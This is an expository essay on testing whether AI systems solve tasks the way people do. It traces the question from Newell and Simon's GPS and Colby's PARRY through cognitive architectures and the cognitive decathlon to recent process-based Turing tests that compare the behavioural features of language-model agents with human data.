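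Machines can also outscore people on performance measures. A cognitive Turing test counts perfect recall against a system, which makes little sense if the aim is to measure its capability. Burnell and colleagues expect AI systems to have some cognitive processes that people lack, and not to need some that people use. A test that rewarded only human methods would underrate such systems.

The third argument, a practical one, is that an employer who wants software repaired, or a government worried about a dangerous ability, mainly needs to know what a system can do. Burnell and colleagues expect a system that cannot plan to struggle with long tasks, and one with poor social understanding to struggle with people. They acknowledge that researchers still have to show how well scores on each faculty predict such results, and they recommend testing a system directly on the work it will do.

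### Whether the label shows that the faculty was used

These are good reasons to measure performance, but they do not justify treating a score for "memory" or "reasoning" as evidence that the system used memory or reasoning. Such labels usually describe how people do the task. Repeating a list of digits tests a person's memory because the list is gone once they have heard it. A language model that still has the list in the text it is processing can copy it, so it is doing a different task even if it gets the same score.

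In a similar example from Burnell and colleagues, a test of historical knowledge measures a system's ability to search if the system can use the internet. They propose deciding which tools to allow for each test and giving people the same ones. Barring internet search removes the most obvious substitute for memory, but it cannot rule out substitutes inside the system.

The problem is clearer with their definition of reasoning, which normally excludes automatic pattern matching. A correct answer could come from either reasoning or pattern matching, so to apply the definition they would need some evidence of how the system reached the answer.

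The same difficulty arises in the hidden-rule task that Cui and colleagues adapted from the psychologist Peter Wason. The model receives three numbers that follow a rule, can test up to 20 other triplets, and then gives its answer. With its reasoning mode off, Alibaba's Qwen3-Plus found the rule in 27 percent of English trials, after an average of 5.4 tests. With reasoning on, it found the rule in 46 percent of trials, after an average of 0.3 tests.

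Cui and colleagues score fewer tests as more efficient induction, so reasoning mode improved both accuracy and efficiency. But they interpret the missing tests as a sign that the model was guessing from superficial patterns. They may be right, or the model may have considered and rejected several rules in its private reasoning before it answered. Accuracy and the number of tests are not enough to tell which happened, yet the item is labeled "inductive reasoning" either way.

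More varied tasks would help. Burnell and colleagues want several kinds of task for each faculty, because a trick that works on multiple-choice questions may fail on open-ended ones. Each new kind of task rules out some shortcuts, as with Block's lookup table, but the remaining methods may not be human ones.

How a system succeeds can determine where it will fail, so the label matters even to someone who cares only about results. The ARC Prize Foundation tested Claude Opus 4.6 with software from Duke University that let it run code to examine its earlier moves. The software raised the model's score from 0 to 97.1 percent on a version of one game, but on another game the model scored 0 with or without it.

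## Cognitive loops and the first tests of models of human thought

In the late 1950s, long before benchmarks were described as cognitive, Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and Cliff Shaw wrote the General Problem Solver (GPS), both an early AI program and a theory of human problem solving. A solved problem showed that the program worked, but Newell and Simon also wanted to know whether people solved it the same way.

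### Thinking aloud

Newell and Simon asked people to think aloud while working on a problem. They then ran GPS on the same problem, had it print each goal it set and each rule it tried, and compared the printout with the protocol, a transcript of the person's words. Where the two differed, they could change the program and try again. They also kept out of their programs anything people cannot do, such as very rapid arithmetic.

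GPS looks for differences between the current expression and the target expression. It picks a difference, finds a rule that might reduce it, and tries to apply the rule. If the rule does not fit yet, GPS sets a new goal of changing the current expression until the rule fits.

In *GPS, a Program that Simulates Human Thought* (1961), Newell and Simon followed a student through a puzzle in symbolic logic. The student had to turn

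(if R then not P) and (if not R then Q)

into

not (not Q and P)

using a list of twelve rules. Only three of them matter here. Rule 6 exchanges "if A then B" for "not A or B". Rule 7 turns "(A or B) and (A or C)" into "A or (B and C)". Rule 8 keeps one half of an "and" expression and drops the other.

| The student | GPS |
|---|---|
| Considers rule 8, then sees that it would lose either Q or P | Tries rule 8 on each half in turn, finds Q or P missing, and rejects both results |
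| Wants to use rule 7, so applies rule 6 to both halves to remove "if ... then" | Wants to use rule 7, so applies rule 6 to the left half and then to the right |
| Sees that rule 7 still fails, because one half has "R" and the other "not R" | Finds the same mismatch |
| Decides that rule 6 should have changed only the left half, and goes back | Applies rule 6 to the right half again, which restores its "if ... then" |
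| Tries rule 7, sees that "if ... then" blocks it, and gets stuck | Finds the same obstacle and runs out of things to try |

The match is more impressive because both solvers made the same mistake. Any successful solver has to find some correct steps, but two solvers with different methods would have no particular reason to share a mistake. Both had rejected using rule 8 to separate the two halves, which is the first step of a short solution. After that step, other rules on the list turn "if R then not P" into "if P then not R", join that to "if not R then Q" to give "if P then Q", and rewrite the result as the target.

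The two records also differ. The student changed both halves at once and later regretted it, while GPS could not review its earlier decisions and reached the same expression by applying a rule again. GPS also set a goal of removing R, which the student never mentioned. The student may have had that goal without saying so, and a transcript cannot show whether this happened. Even a perfect match between the two records would therefore not establish strong equivalence.

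The larger problem was how to score the comparison. *A Resemblance Test for the Validation of a Computer Simulation* (Colby, Hilf and colleagues, 1971) quotes Newell's admission that a person can assess each instance, but that nobody had a technique for quantifying the match or summarising many instances. Waterman and Newell tried to automate part of the work with PAS-I, a program that takes what a person says while solving a problem and produces a description of how their knowledge changes. That would leave less to the analyst's discretion, though someone would still have to decide how much agreement is enough.

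### PARRY and the psychiatrists

Kenneth Colby, a psychiatrist in Stanford's computer science department, wanted a test that produced numerical results. His program PARRY simulated a paranoid patient in a psychiatric interview by teletype. *Can Expert Judges, Using Transcripts of Teletyped Psychiatric Interviews* (Colby and Hilf, 1972) describes how it worked. PARRY checked each message from the doctor for insults, threats and other signs of hostility. Insults raised its anger level, physical threats raised its fear level, and its mistrust level rose with both. Friendly or neutral messages lowered all three. PARRY then picked a reply from prepared lists based on the message, the topic and the three levels. For example, if anger was high and the other two were moderate, it might answer an insult with "Do you know what you are doing?"

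When they introduced PARRY, Colby, Weber and Hilf (1971) said they would consider the simulation successful if psychiatrists could not distinguish its behaviour from a person's in a diagnostic interview. In the first test, eight psychiatrists each interviewed a hospital patient and PARRY by teletype, without being told that either might be a program. After every reply, they rated from 0 to 9 how paranoid it was and how paranoid the patient seemed overall. Another 33 psychiatrists rated transcripts of the same interviews. They also rated an interview with a patient who was not paranoid, and nearly all of those ratings were zero, so the psychiatrists were not rating everyone interviewed by teletype as paranoid.

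PARRY came in two versions. The strong one had delusions about the Mafia and became angry and afraid quickly, while the weak one was only suspicious. The table shows how many psychiatrists rated each interviewee as more paranoid by the end.

| Version | PARRY | Tied | Patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 11 | 4 | 2 |
| Weak | 4 | 2 | 18 |
| Both | 15 | 6 | 20 |

Colby and colleagues left out the ties and found that psychiatrists had judged PARRY more paranoid in 15 of the remaining 35 ratings, or 43 percent. They considered this close enough to half to call the model a good simulation. But the total is close to even only because it combines a version that was usually rated more paranoid than the patients with one that was usually rated less paranoid. The difference between the versions is better evidence. Colby's team had changed settings meant to control paranoia, and psychiatrists who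 knew nothing about those settings noticed the difference.

The human sample was also very small, with only four patients, one of whom was interviewed four times. One of the researchers also helped PARRY by correcting the doctors' spelling before their messages reached it, a step the researchers considered unnecessary for the patients.

In the second test, judges had to say which interviewee was the machine. Colby and Hilf sent pairs of transcripts to 100 psychiatrists. Of the 41 who replied, 21 were right and 20 were wrong. Of the 67 computer scientists who also answered, 32 were right and 35 were wrong. Both results are very close to guessing, though with so few psychiatrists, their true rate of correct answers could be anywhere from about 36 to 66 percent. All of these judges read finished interviews conducted by doctors who had not been looking for a machine. Colby and Hilf admitted that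 the program would fail if experts in both psychiatry and computing could ask the questions themselves.

### Why a model of paranoia had to fool psychiatrists

Judges who know a computer is involved ask questions meant to expose it, and these may not be about paranoia. Colby and colleagues therefore didn't tell the interviewers that a program was involved, and had them rate the illness. They adapted the idea from the psychologist Robert Abelson. In his version, judges first try to tell a man from a woman by their work on some task, and might be right 70 percent of the time. A program then secretly replaces the man. If the judges are then right 90 percent of the time, the program is "too male", and at 55 percent it is not male enough. Unlike a simple pass or fail, this result shows the programmer what to change.

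Paranoia suited this method because psychiatrists agree on it unusually often, about 85 to 95 percent of the time. The test could also refute the model, because a theory of paranoia would be wrong if no psychiatrist found the talk it produced paranoid. Passing was less conclusive. Colby and colleagues called a successful simulation a good first step towards an explanation. They suggested stronger evidence, such as PARRY showing a new feature that researchers then found in patients, or a treatment that changed the model also working on people, but said they were still some distance from either. Colby and Hilf were less cautious a year later, writing that describing the mechanisms behind a successful simulation explains the process it simulates.

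Critics objected that many mechanisms could produce the same conversation. Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote ELIZA, published a satirical letter in 1974 announcing a program that simulated an autistic patient by never responding to anything. An idle typewriter would behave the same way, so matching a patient's behavior is not enough to make a program a model of autism.

Paranoia is forgiving to imitate for a similar reason, because a judge can mistake the program's failures to understand English for symptoms. In one interview, a doctor asked PARRY whether it had been trying to avoid the underworld, and it replied that no one has any power over gangsters. The doctor noticed that this did not answer the question, but suggested that the patient had become too defensive to answer directly. Three clinicians who tried early versions diagnosed brain damage instead. Colby's team attributed those diagnoses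 to the program's poor language comprehension and worked on improving it.

Colby (1974), in *Ten Criticisms of PARRY*, replied to objections including the charge that the program was just a stimulus-response model. PARRY's design is a fair answer to that charge, because the program can reply differently to the same question when anger or mistrust has built up. Colby also defended giving PARRY a perfect memory, arguing that forgetting had no bearing on paranoia. This is reasonable for a theory of one process, but it means PARRY was never meant to resemble the rest of the patient's mind. Weizenbaum's objection is harder to answer, because Colby had a theory of what happens inside a paranoid person, but his judges saw only the program's output and could at best establish that it matched a patient's.

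### What happens in one cycle

PARRY modelled only one condition, and GPS only one kind of problem. Newell came to think that psychology needed theories that covered many tasks with the same machinery. Such a theory, called a cognitive architecture, specifies memories and basic operations that stay fixed while the knowledge changes from task to task. The machinery repeats a cognitive loop, and architectures differ in what happens during each pass.

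In Soar, which Newell developed with John Laird and Paul Rosenbloom in the 1980s, the cycle goes as follows:

1. The senses put "the light is red" into working memory, which holds the current situation.
2. Every rule that fits the situation fires at once. Some rules propose actions, called operators, such as braking or changing lane, and others express preferences between them.
3. A fixed procedure compares the preferences and selects one operator.
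4. More rules carry out the operator, for example by sending a command to the foot.

If the preferences do not settle the choice, Soar reaches an impasse. It then treats the choice as a new problem, works on it in further cycles, and saves the result as a new rule. The next time the same situation arises, the rule fires immediately. This is Soar's account of why people get faster with practice.

ACT-R's modules for vision, memory, movement and goals all work at the same time. Each module passes information through a buffer that holds one item. A central system compares its rules with the contents of the buffers, picks the matching rule that has been most useful, and fires it. The rule might make the memory module retrieve a fact or the movement module press the brake. Only one rule can fire at a time, so ACT-R predicts that two tasks will sometimes delay each other even if one uses the eyes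 and the other the hands.

Stan Franklin and his colleagues at the University of Memphis developed LIDA, which follows the psychologist Bernard Baars's theory of consciousness. LIDA first combines what it perceives with relevant memories to build a picture of the situation. Parts of that picture then compete for attention, and LIDA broadcasts the winner to all its other components. In the example, the red light would probably beat the song on the radio. The broadcast leads to learning and brings up possible actions, and LIDA selects one.

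| Architecture | What one cycle covers | Time its developers give |
|---|---|---|
| Soar | The choice of one operator | About 50 milliseconds; Newell's earlier estimate was roughly 100 |
| ACT-R | The firing of one rule | About 50 milliseconds |
| LIDA | Everything from perception to the choice of an action | 260 to 390 milliseconds |

These figures are claims about people. A modern computer can run a Soar cycle in far less than 50 milliseconds.

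### Checking the cycle against reaction times

The simplest check is to add up the steps. Take a person who presses a key as soon as a light appears. An ACT-R model might need 50 milliseconds for a rule that directs attention to the light, 85 for vision to identify it, 50 for a rule that orders the keypress, and 60 to start a movement it has already prepared and close the key:

50 + 85 + 50 + 60 = 245 milliseconds.

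People usually take 200 to 300 milliseconds, so the model does well, and LIDA does fairly well. In *The Timing of the Cognitive Cycle* (2011), Tamas Madl, Baars and Franklin used brain-recording studies to estimate LIDA's timing. They estimated that the broadcast occurs 200 to 280 milliseconds after the light appears and that selecting an action takes another 60 to 110, which gives the range in the table. They also built a LIDA agent for a similar task, and its times were comparable to people's.

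Both totals are plausible, so the average reaction time cannot show whether people go through one long cycle or several short ones. Researchers can learn more by changing the task and predicting how the time will change, as Sternberg did with his lists of digits. In ACT-R, the time to retrieve a fact is

T = F × e^(−A),

where A is the fact's activation, which rises with practice and recent use, and F is a constant that sets the scale. Raising A by about 0.7 halves the time. Activation also falls when a cue leads to many facts, so the theory predicts that people who have learned three facts about a lawyer will take longer to recognise one of them than people who have learned only one. Anderson found this effect in experiments in the 1970s.

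Researchers often choose F to fit the experiment at hand, so matching the average is only weak evidence for a model. The order of the conditions and the relative sizes of the gaps between them are better tests, particularly if one set of parameter values works across several experiments.

### The loop in language-model agents

A language-model agent is a program that repeatedly calls a language model and gives it access to tools. Theodore Sumers, Shunyu Yao and colleagues used the vocabulary of Soar and ACT-R to describe these agents in *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (2023), usually called CoALA. Their agent has a working memory for the current situation and long-term memories for past events, facts and skills. In each cycle, it proposes actions, evaluates them and selects one, using its memories and the language model's reasoning as needed. It then carries out the action,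 such as running code or saving a note for later. The result goes into working memory, and the cycle starts again.

This is very close to Soar's cycle in design, but the steps are much less uniform. An engineer can read each of Soar's rules and see which one proposed an action. In a language-model agent, most of the equivalent knowledge is spread through the network's weights. One call to the model might propose a single action, or compare twenty plans and choose one. The designer also decides what the agent keeps from one cycle to the next, which accounts for much of the gap between the two ARC-AGI-3 setups.

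The cycle also has no characteristic length. A call to the model can take one second or several minutes, depending on the hardware and how much text the model writes, so researchers have no fixed figure to compare with human reaction times. Sumers and colleagues offered their framework as a way to describe and design agents, and it does not depend on people working like this. Such an agent has a cognitive loop, but researchers would need to compare what it does on each pass with what people do before calling this a process match.

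### The Newell test

In 2003, John Anderson and Christian Lebiere tried to turn Newell's hopes for broad theories into a test. *The Newell Test for a Theory of Cognition* gives twelve criteria distilled from two lists Newell had published.

| Criterion | Question for the theory |
|---|---|
| Flexible behaviour | Can it learn to do almost anything, within human limits? |
| Real-time performance | On its own timing assumptions, is it as fast as people? |
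| Adaptive behaviour | Does it behave usefully in the real world? |
| Vast knowledge | How does it cope as its knowledge grows? |
| Dynamic behaviour | Can it handle a changing, unpredictable environment? |
| Knowledge integration | Can it combine what it knows to draw new conclusions? |
| Natural language | Could it take a language test? |
| Consciousness | Can it account for self-awareness? |
| Learning | Does it learn in all the ways people do? |
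| Development | Does it explain how children's abilities grow? |
| Evolution | Does it explain how the mind could have evolved? |
| Brain realisation | Do its parts correspond to parts of the brain? |

Anderson and Lebiere applied the criteria to ACT-R and to classical connectionism, the neural network models that David Rumelhart, James McClelland and others built in the 1980s. ACT-R did very well on real-time performance and dynamic behaviour. The networks did badly on real-time performance because the number of steps a network takes doesn't correspond to a fixed amount of time. But they did better than ACT-R on language, development and brain realisation, partly because of detailed models of how children learn the past tense of English verbs. Both theories did poorly on evolution.

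Anderson was grading his own theory, which is an obvious weakness, though he and Lebiere gave it some poor grades. The criteria are also too broad to score consistently without agreed tasks. A current language model could easily take a language test and knows far more than any ACT-R model, but it would face the same objection about timing as the early networks.

Anderson and Lebiere wanted the grades to show researchers where their theories needed work, and to some extent they did. Anderson's group later matched ACT-R's modules to brain regions and tested the matches with brain scans. But the Newell test never became a regular examination with fixed tasks and independent graders. Simpson and Twardy write in *Refining the Cognitive Decathlon* that Anderson and Lebiere had said their article could serve as a proposal for the events of a "cognitive decathlon", an idea the researcher Vere had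 suggested in the early 1990s. Vere's contestants would need to beat other all-rounders over the whole set of events, but not specialised programs at any one event.

### The cognitive decathlon

Mueller designed a decathlon of this kind for DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense. DARPA wanted agents with real or simulated bodies that could learn and be taught like a person. Mueller aimed to match the abilities of a two-year-old child. Despite its name, the decathlon had about twenty tasks, in six groups: recognising objects and events, searching and navigating, copying manual actions, remembering, learning words, and moving the eyes and hands.

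Mueller distinguished several standards for agents. Competence means doing a task at least as well as the target. Resemblance means also reproducing the main patterns in human performance, including typical errors. Verisimilitude is stricter and means that nobody could pick out the agent's results from a set of human results. The strictest standard requires the agent to produce the same spread of results as a sample of people when it repeats the task. Agents in the decathlon would have to show competence at first and resemblance later.

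The later stage would have made the decathlon a cognitive test. For example, an agent searching boxes for a hidden light should sometimes recheck a box, about as often as people do. When it decides whether it has seen some objects before, longer study should increase its correct recognitions and reduce its false ones.

Mueller expected agents' reaching movements to follow Fitts's law, under which movement time rises with the logarithm of the target's distance divided by its width. If a target 1 centimetre wide is placed 8, 16 or 32 centimetres away, each doubling of the distance should add the same amount of time. A robot arm that moved at a constant speed would instead take twice as long with each doubling, so it could hit the target every time without moving like a person.

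In another task, the agent must visit several lights by a short route. Ten lights can be visited in 3,628,800 different orders, and a program that checks them all soon becomes too slow to be practical as lights are added. People find routes only about 5 percent longer than the shortest, and the time they take rises roughly in proportion to the number of lights. Mueller took this as a sign that they use a fundamentally different method, probably one that relies on vision. An agent that matched people on both measures would not be checking every order, but it might not be using the human method either, since other programming shortcuts also find good routes quickly.

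The choice of a two-year-old also complicates the comparison with human data, because several of the patterns, including Fitts's law, come from research on adults, and a toddler may not show them in the same form. The new experiments Mueller planned to fill gaps in the data would have been essential here.

DARPA did not fund the programme's later phases, and when Mueller described the decathlon in 2008, nobody had used it to test an agent.

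Simpson and Twardy proposed revising the decathlon at a workshop that August. They compared its tasks with the ten broad abilities of the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which Hendrycks, Song and colleagues used seventeen years later to define AGI. The decathlon tested vision and long-term memory well but needed more tests of reasoning about new problems, reading and writing, arithmetic, and speed. To fill some of these gaps, they turned to a set of computerised tests designed to assess people for particular jobs.

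Simpson and Twardy were wary of ordinary IQ tests, partly because a 960-line program had reached average human scores on several of them. Many of the alternative tests were also easy to cheat on. One shows a series of numbers and asks whether the current number matches the one a certain distance back. People find this demanding, but a program can do it easily by storing the whole list. Simpson and Twardy considered barring some systems because of their design, which would make the score depend on how a system worked internally. They also favoured a test that switches unpredictably between tasks, so that a collection of separate tricks would not be enough.

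The revision moved the decathlon closer to a capability benchmark, because Simpson and Twardy did not insist on duplicating human performance. They wanted to make most tests harder until they found the system's limit. But they also saw value in testing for one human weakness, which the Stroop test measures. People are slow to name the colour of a word such as "red" when it is printed in another colour, because they read the word automatically. A simple neural network showed the same interference after its designers gave it more practice at reading words than at naming colours. Simpson and Twardy therefore recommended the Stroop test for systems that are supposed to learn as people do.

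They hoped for a website where researchers could enter their agents and compare the results with people's. When they presented the revision, they still had to find tests for the remaining gaps and work out how to give the tests to a machine.

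## The Process Turing Test: comparing how tasks are done

In May 2026, Rmus, Hardy, Griffiths and Agrawal released CogCAPTCHA30, a set of 30 short tasks for people and AI agents. One is the picture test in which a website asks visitors to select every square showing, for example, a traffic light. The other 29 are classic experiments from cognitive psychology. The AI agents receive the tasks as screenshots and reply in text.

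The picture test is a small Turing test with a computer as the judge. Agrawal, in *Proof of Human as a research agenda, not a product feature*, traces it to a team at Carnegie Mellon University that built the first CAPTCHA ("Completely Automated Public Turing test to tell Computers and Humans Apart") in 2000. AI systems now recognise traffic lights easily, so a correct answer no longer identifies a person. In the Process Turing Test, Rmus and colleagues looked instead at how people and agents reach the answer.

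### The tasks and the players

The tasks cover memory, attention, perception, planning, decisions and control of movement. For each one, Rmus and colleagues measured performance and several process features.

| Task | What the player does | Some of the process features |
|---|---|---|
| Picture CAPTCHA | Selects every square that shows a given object | Order of the clicks, changes of direction, surplus squares |
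| Information sampling | Turns over number tiles in two rows, then says which row has the higher values | Tiles turned over on easy, medium and hard rounds |
| Wisconsin card sorting | Works out a hidden sorting rule, which later changes | Mistakes when the rule changes, slowing down after a mistake |
| Pointing | Clicks targets of different sizes at different distances | How steeply time rises with difficulty, precision of the clicks |
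| Ultimatum game | Accepts or rejects another player's offer to split some money | How often the player rejects unfair offers |

Rmus and colleagues kept data from 97 people and compared them with 150 runs by agents that used GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The agents received screenshots with a short prompt and replied in a fixed format, for example by giving screen coordinates to click.

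### The Iowa Gambling Task worked through

In the Iowa Gambling Task, a player picks cards from four decks, and each card wins or loses money. Decks C and D are less risky than A and B and pay better in the long run, but the player has to find this out. Psychologists usually allow a hundred choices, but Rmus and colleagues allowed only ten.

Here are two invented players who happen to win and lose on the same turns.

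| Turn | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result | win | loss | win | win | win | loss | win | win | loss | win |
| Player 1 | A | A | C | C | D | D | C | C | D | C |
| Player 2 | A | B | C | C | C | C | C | C | C | C |

Both pick from the good decks eight times out of ten, so they would score the same if only good choices were counted, but their process features differ.

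| Feature | Meaning | Player 1 | Player 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning slope | Share of good decks in the last five turns, minus the share in the first five | 40 points | 40 points |
| Win-stay | Repeats the choice after a win | 4 of 6 (67%) | 5 of 6 (83%) |
| Lose-shift | Changes deck after a loss | 3 of 3 (100%) | 1 of 3 (33%) |
| Stickiness | Repeats the previous choice, whatever the result | 4 of 9 (44%) | 7 of 9 (78%) |
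| Deck entropy | Spread over the decks, from 0 (one deck only) to 2 (all four equally) | 1.49 | 0.92 |

Player 1 seems to react to the last card. Player 2 seems to have settled on deck C by the third turn and to treat a single loss there as bad luck. The learning slope does not show this difference, because both players moved to the good decks equally fast.

When a player has only three losses to react to, one different choice would move their lose-shift rate by 33 percentage points. The features therefore provide very little information about one player on one run and are useful only when averaged over many runs.

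*Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) went further than counting by fitting a mathematical model of learning to choices in the same gambling task. In that model, a player remembers a value for each deck, and the memory decays over time. The paper compared the fitted parameters for people and language models, which gets a little closer to the steps behind the choices if the learning model is right for both.

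### Measuring the difference

Rmus and colleagues use two measures, Cohen's d and the AUC. Cohen's d is the difference between two groups' averages, divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how much the members of a group typically vary). Suppose people change decks after 60 percent of losses on average, agents do so after 45 percent, and the standard deviation in each group is 20 points. Then

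d = (60 − 45) / 20 = 0.75.

The groups would still overlap a lot. If both formed bell curves, a randomly chosen person would have a higher lose-shift rate than a randomly chosen agent only about 70 percent of the time. Rmus and colleagues ignore the direction of the difference and average d over all of a task's features, so a result of 0 would mean the agents' average equals people's on every feature.

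The AUC measures how well a classifier ranks people above machines. Suppose a classifier rates six players on how human they look, and gives three people 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 and three agents 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. There are nine ways to pair a person with an agent. The person has the higher rating in every pair except 0.4 and 0.6, so the AUC is 8/9, or 0.89.

The AUC differs from the share of players that the classifier identifies correctly, which depends on the cutoff between "human" and "machine". As a rough guide, if the ratings form two bell curves of equal width and the groups are the same size, the classifier can identify about 80 percent of players correctly at an AUC of 0.88 and about 54 percent at an AUC of 0.55.

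### Equal scores, different features

On the 13 tasks where agents and people scored about equally well, the AUC was 0.88 using process features and 0.55 using scores alone.

The lower figure follows largely from the choice of tasks, because a classifier that sees only scores can barely distinguish two groups with similar scores. The main finding is therefore the 0.88, which shows that agents can match people's results while leaving a clearly different record of how they got them. This does not mean that scores are useless for telling people from agents in general, because on the other 17 tasks the scores differed too.

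Scores and process features also overlap. In one task, the player predicts the next item in a sequence, and five of the six process features are the player's accuracy at each of five difficulty levels. These features can reveal something about method, since a player who gets every easy sequence right and every hard one wrong is probably working differently from one who gets 60 percent right at every level. But they are still scores for parts of the task, and a classifier that receives several partial scores should do better than one that receives only the total.

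Roundtable's *CAPTCHAs can still detect AI agents* adds a comparison across all thirty tasks. Rmus, Hardy and Agrawal wrote this summary of their research at Roundtable, a company that sells human verification to websites. For each task, they measured how close agents came to people in score and in process, and found the two measures uncorrelated. Thirty tasks are too few to rule out a modest correlation, but enough to reveal a strong one. In the picture CAPTCHA, people and agents scored about equally well but differed in the order of their clicks and in how many extra squares they selected.

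In *CogArena*, Fernandez, Zhou and colleagues (2026) at the University of California, Los Angeles, found a similar gap with different tasks and models. They had four inexpensive models each do ten behavioural experiments in a web browser, ten times each. They checked the data for "signatures", patterns that people reliably produce in these experiments. In the sessions that passed every check for completion, the models reproduced only 40 percent of the signatures that could be tested. In every session with enough data to check, they showed the human tendency to cooperate with an opponent who had just cooperated. But in a foraging task, where people stay longer in one place if the next is harder to reach, no model did so in any of the 32 sessions that allowed the test.

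Fernandez and colleagues separate signatures that good performance requires, such as staying longer when travel takes more time or effort, from preferences and biases that it doesn't. Agents reproduced 31 percent of the required signatures and 66 percent of the preferences and biases. Many of the mismatches in CogArena therefore come from playing badly, and are weak evidence of how a competent agent would do the task. The 13 tasks with equal scores are better evidence, because poor overall performance cannot explain the differences there.

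### Which models came closest to people

Rmus and colleagues then examined three tasks more closely and added two models. Qwen2.5 is a small language model with 1.5 billion parameters, and Centaur is a much larger one trained on millions of choices people made in psychology experiments. The table gives each model's average distance from people, measured in Cohen's d.

| Task | Centaur | Qwen2.5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
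|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information sampling | 0.15 | 0.89 | 1.26 | 0.27 | 1.15 |
| Iowa gambling | 0.42 | 0.81 | 0.56 | 1.91 | 3.32 |
| Wisconsin card sorting | 0.76 | 0.88 | 1.38 | 1.91 | 0.48 |
| Average | 0.44 | 0.86 | 1.07 | 1.36 | 1.65 |

Roundtable concludes from the averages that models are becoming more capable without becoming more like people. The evidence for this is thin, because the table compares one small model with three large ones at a single point in time and so doesn't show a trend. On each of the three tasks, a large model was also closer to people than Qwen2.5 was: GPT-5 on information sampling, Gemini on gambling and Claude on card sorting. Qwen2.5 has the best average because it was never very far from people, whereas each large model was far from them on at least one task.

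The table does support the weaker conclusion that capability alone does not make a model do tasks much as people do. It also shows that the agents do not all do these tasks the same way. Of the five models, Claude was the furthest from people in the gambling task and the closest in card sorting.

### Training a model to match the features

If process features are used as a sign of human-likeness, it matters whether a developer can produce them on purpose. Rmus and colleagues tested this with Qwen2.5 on the same three tasks. They trained one version to imitate people's individual choices, and another to do that and also match people's averages on ten process features, such as the win-stay rate.

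Before training, Qwen2.5's average distance from people was 0.86. Training it to imitate choices reduced the distance to 0.40, and training it to match features reduced it to 0.22. A model can imitate single choices fairly well and still miss the overall pattern because small errors compound. For example, if people repeat a choice 70 percent of the time and a model does so 60 percent of the time, the chance of five repeats in a row is 17 percent for people and 8 percent for the model.

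A distance of 0.22 is very small for a sample of this size. Rmus and colleagues split their human data into groups of 47 and 50 to train on one and test against the other. Two groups that size from the same population would differ by about 0.16 on an average feature by chance alone. On the features it was trained to match, the model was therefore almost as close to people as one group of people would be to another.

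The resemblance did not extend far beyond those features. Rmus and colleagues trained a classifier that separated people from the three large models and the original Qwen2.5 very well (AUC 0.97), then gave it runs by the model trained on features. They also calculated the energy distance, which compares how groups are spread out as well as their averages. It is twice the average distance between a person and a machine run, minus both the average distance between two people and the average distance between two machine runs, and it is zero for identical groups.

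| What they tested | Runs classified as human | Energy distance from people |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model, on the features used in training | 66% | 0.07 |
| Trained model, on other features of the same tasks | 39% | 0.26 |
| Trained model, on tasks not used in its training | 20% | 0.77 |
| Qwen2.5 before training | 20% | 1.27 |
| The three large models | 0–4% | 1.59–4.36 |

On new tasks, the classifier classified the trained model as human no more often than the original. The energy distance fell from 1.27 to 0.77, which suggests that a little of the benefit carried over. But the version trained only to imitate choices reached 0.76, so training on the features added nothing on this measure.

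Some of the resemblance on other features of the same tasks may be a by-product of training. A model that turns over the same average number of tiles as people will probably be close on the easy rounds too, even without separate training on them. Training on one task does little to produce this resemblance on a new one. A model that learns how often people switch decks after a loss does not thereby learn how many tiles they turn over before they feel sure.

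These results weaken the inference that a model is humanlike in general because it matches people on certain features. In people, a lose-shift rate is a by-product of how they learn and decide, so it goes together with many other habits. The model was trained to match that rate and could do so without acquiring the other habits. The program that recalled digits perfectly and then swapped two of them was an extreme case of this. Richardson and colleagues, who took no part in the experiment, also cite the poor transfer to new tasks in arguing that models trained on human data do not yet work as people do.

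A match on process features is therefore better evidence when the developer did not train for it, so a test needs some features and tasks that the developer has not seen. Rmus and colleagues suggest generating new tasks continually, so that anyone trying to fool the test has to keep adapting. This suits bot detection better than scientific measurement, because researchers could not easily compare results from one year's tasks with results from the next.

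The 20 percent figure is not a limit on what training can achieve. Rmus and colleagues used a very small model, data from about fifty people at a time and three tasks in which every move is a choice from a short list. A larger model, trained on the features of all thirty tasks, might learn something more general. But the classifier had not been trained on any of the trained model's runs. With such examples, it might have caught more than a third of them, even on the features used to train the model.

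### What the interface may contribute

Some of the differences in process features may arise because an agent reads screenshots and types coordinates, while a person uses a mouse. The instructions that Rmus and colleagues print for the two groups show how large this difference in interface can be.

In the information sampling task, people learn that each tile they turn over costs points. The agents are told to find the row with the higher average, but not that tiles cost points. The main process features in this task are counts of tiles, so an agent that turned over more tiles than people might have had no reason to stop. GPT-5 still came close to people, with a distance of 0.27. Claude and Gemini were further away, at 1.15 and 1.26, but those distances may reflect the missing information about cost rather than the way the models think.

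Other tasks have similar problems. In a test of visual memory, people see coloured squares flash up and disappear, then have to click where one of them was. The agents' prompt refers to one image with the squares and another with an empty canvas. If an agent can see both images at once, it can look up the answer, much as a language model can copy a list of digits that is still in its text. People choosing between a small sum now and a larger sum later are told that there are no right or wrong answers, whereas agents are told to reason about the trade-off. In a task where players follow moving dots, the prompt even gives agents a method, updating each target to the nearest dot.

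Timing is the least trustworthy feature. The thirty tasks include measures such as how long a player takes to aim and how much they slow down after a mistake. Fernandez and colleagues found that agents took up to about twelve times as long as people to respond, mostly because each response had to wait for the model to process a screenshot. Because absolute times mostly reflect how fast a company serves its model, they scored only relations within a session, such as whether an agent answers faster on easy trials than on hard ones. The agents passed 30 of 217 such tests. Some of the failures may come from the software. In one task, people respond faster when a cloud of dots moves more clearly in one direction. No agent did, but a single screenshot doesn't show movement.

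The interface cannot fully explain why agents differ from people. Claude, GPT-5 and Gemini all worked through screenshots, yet their distances from people in the gambling task ranged from 0.56 to 3.32. Choosing one of four decks also requires no fine movement, quick reaction or memory of a picture that is no longer on screen. The choice features in the card tasks are therefore more convincing evidence of how agents decide than clicks or timings.

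Researchers could measure the effect of the interface by having people use it. Volunteers would see the same still images as the agents, read the same prompts and type coordinates instead of clicking. If their process features moved closer to the agents', the interface would account for that part of the gap.

### Who ran the test, and on whom

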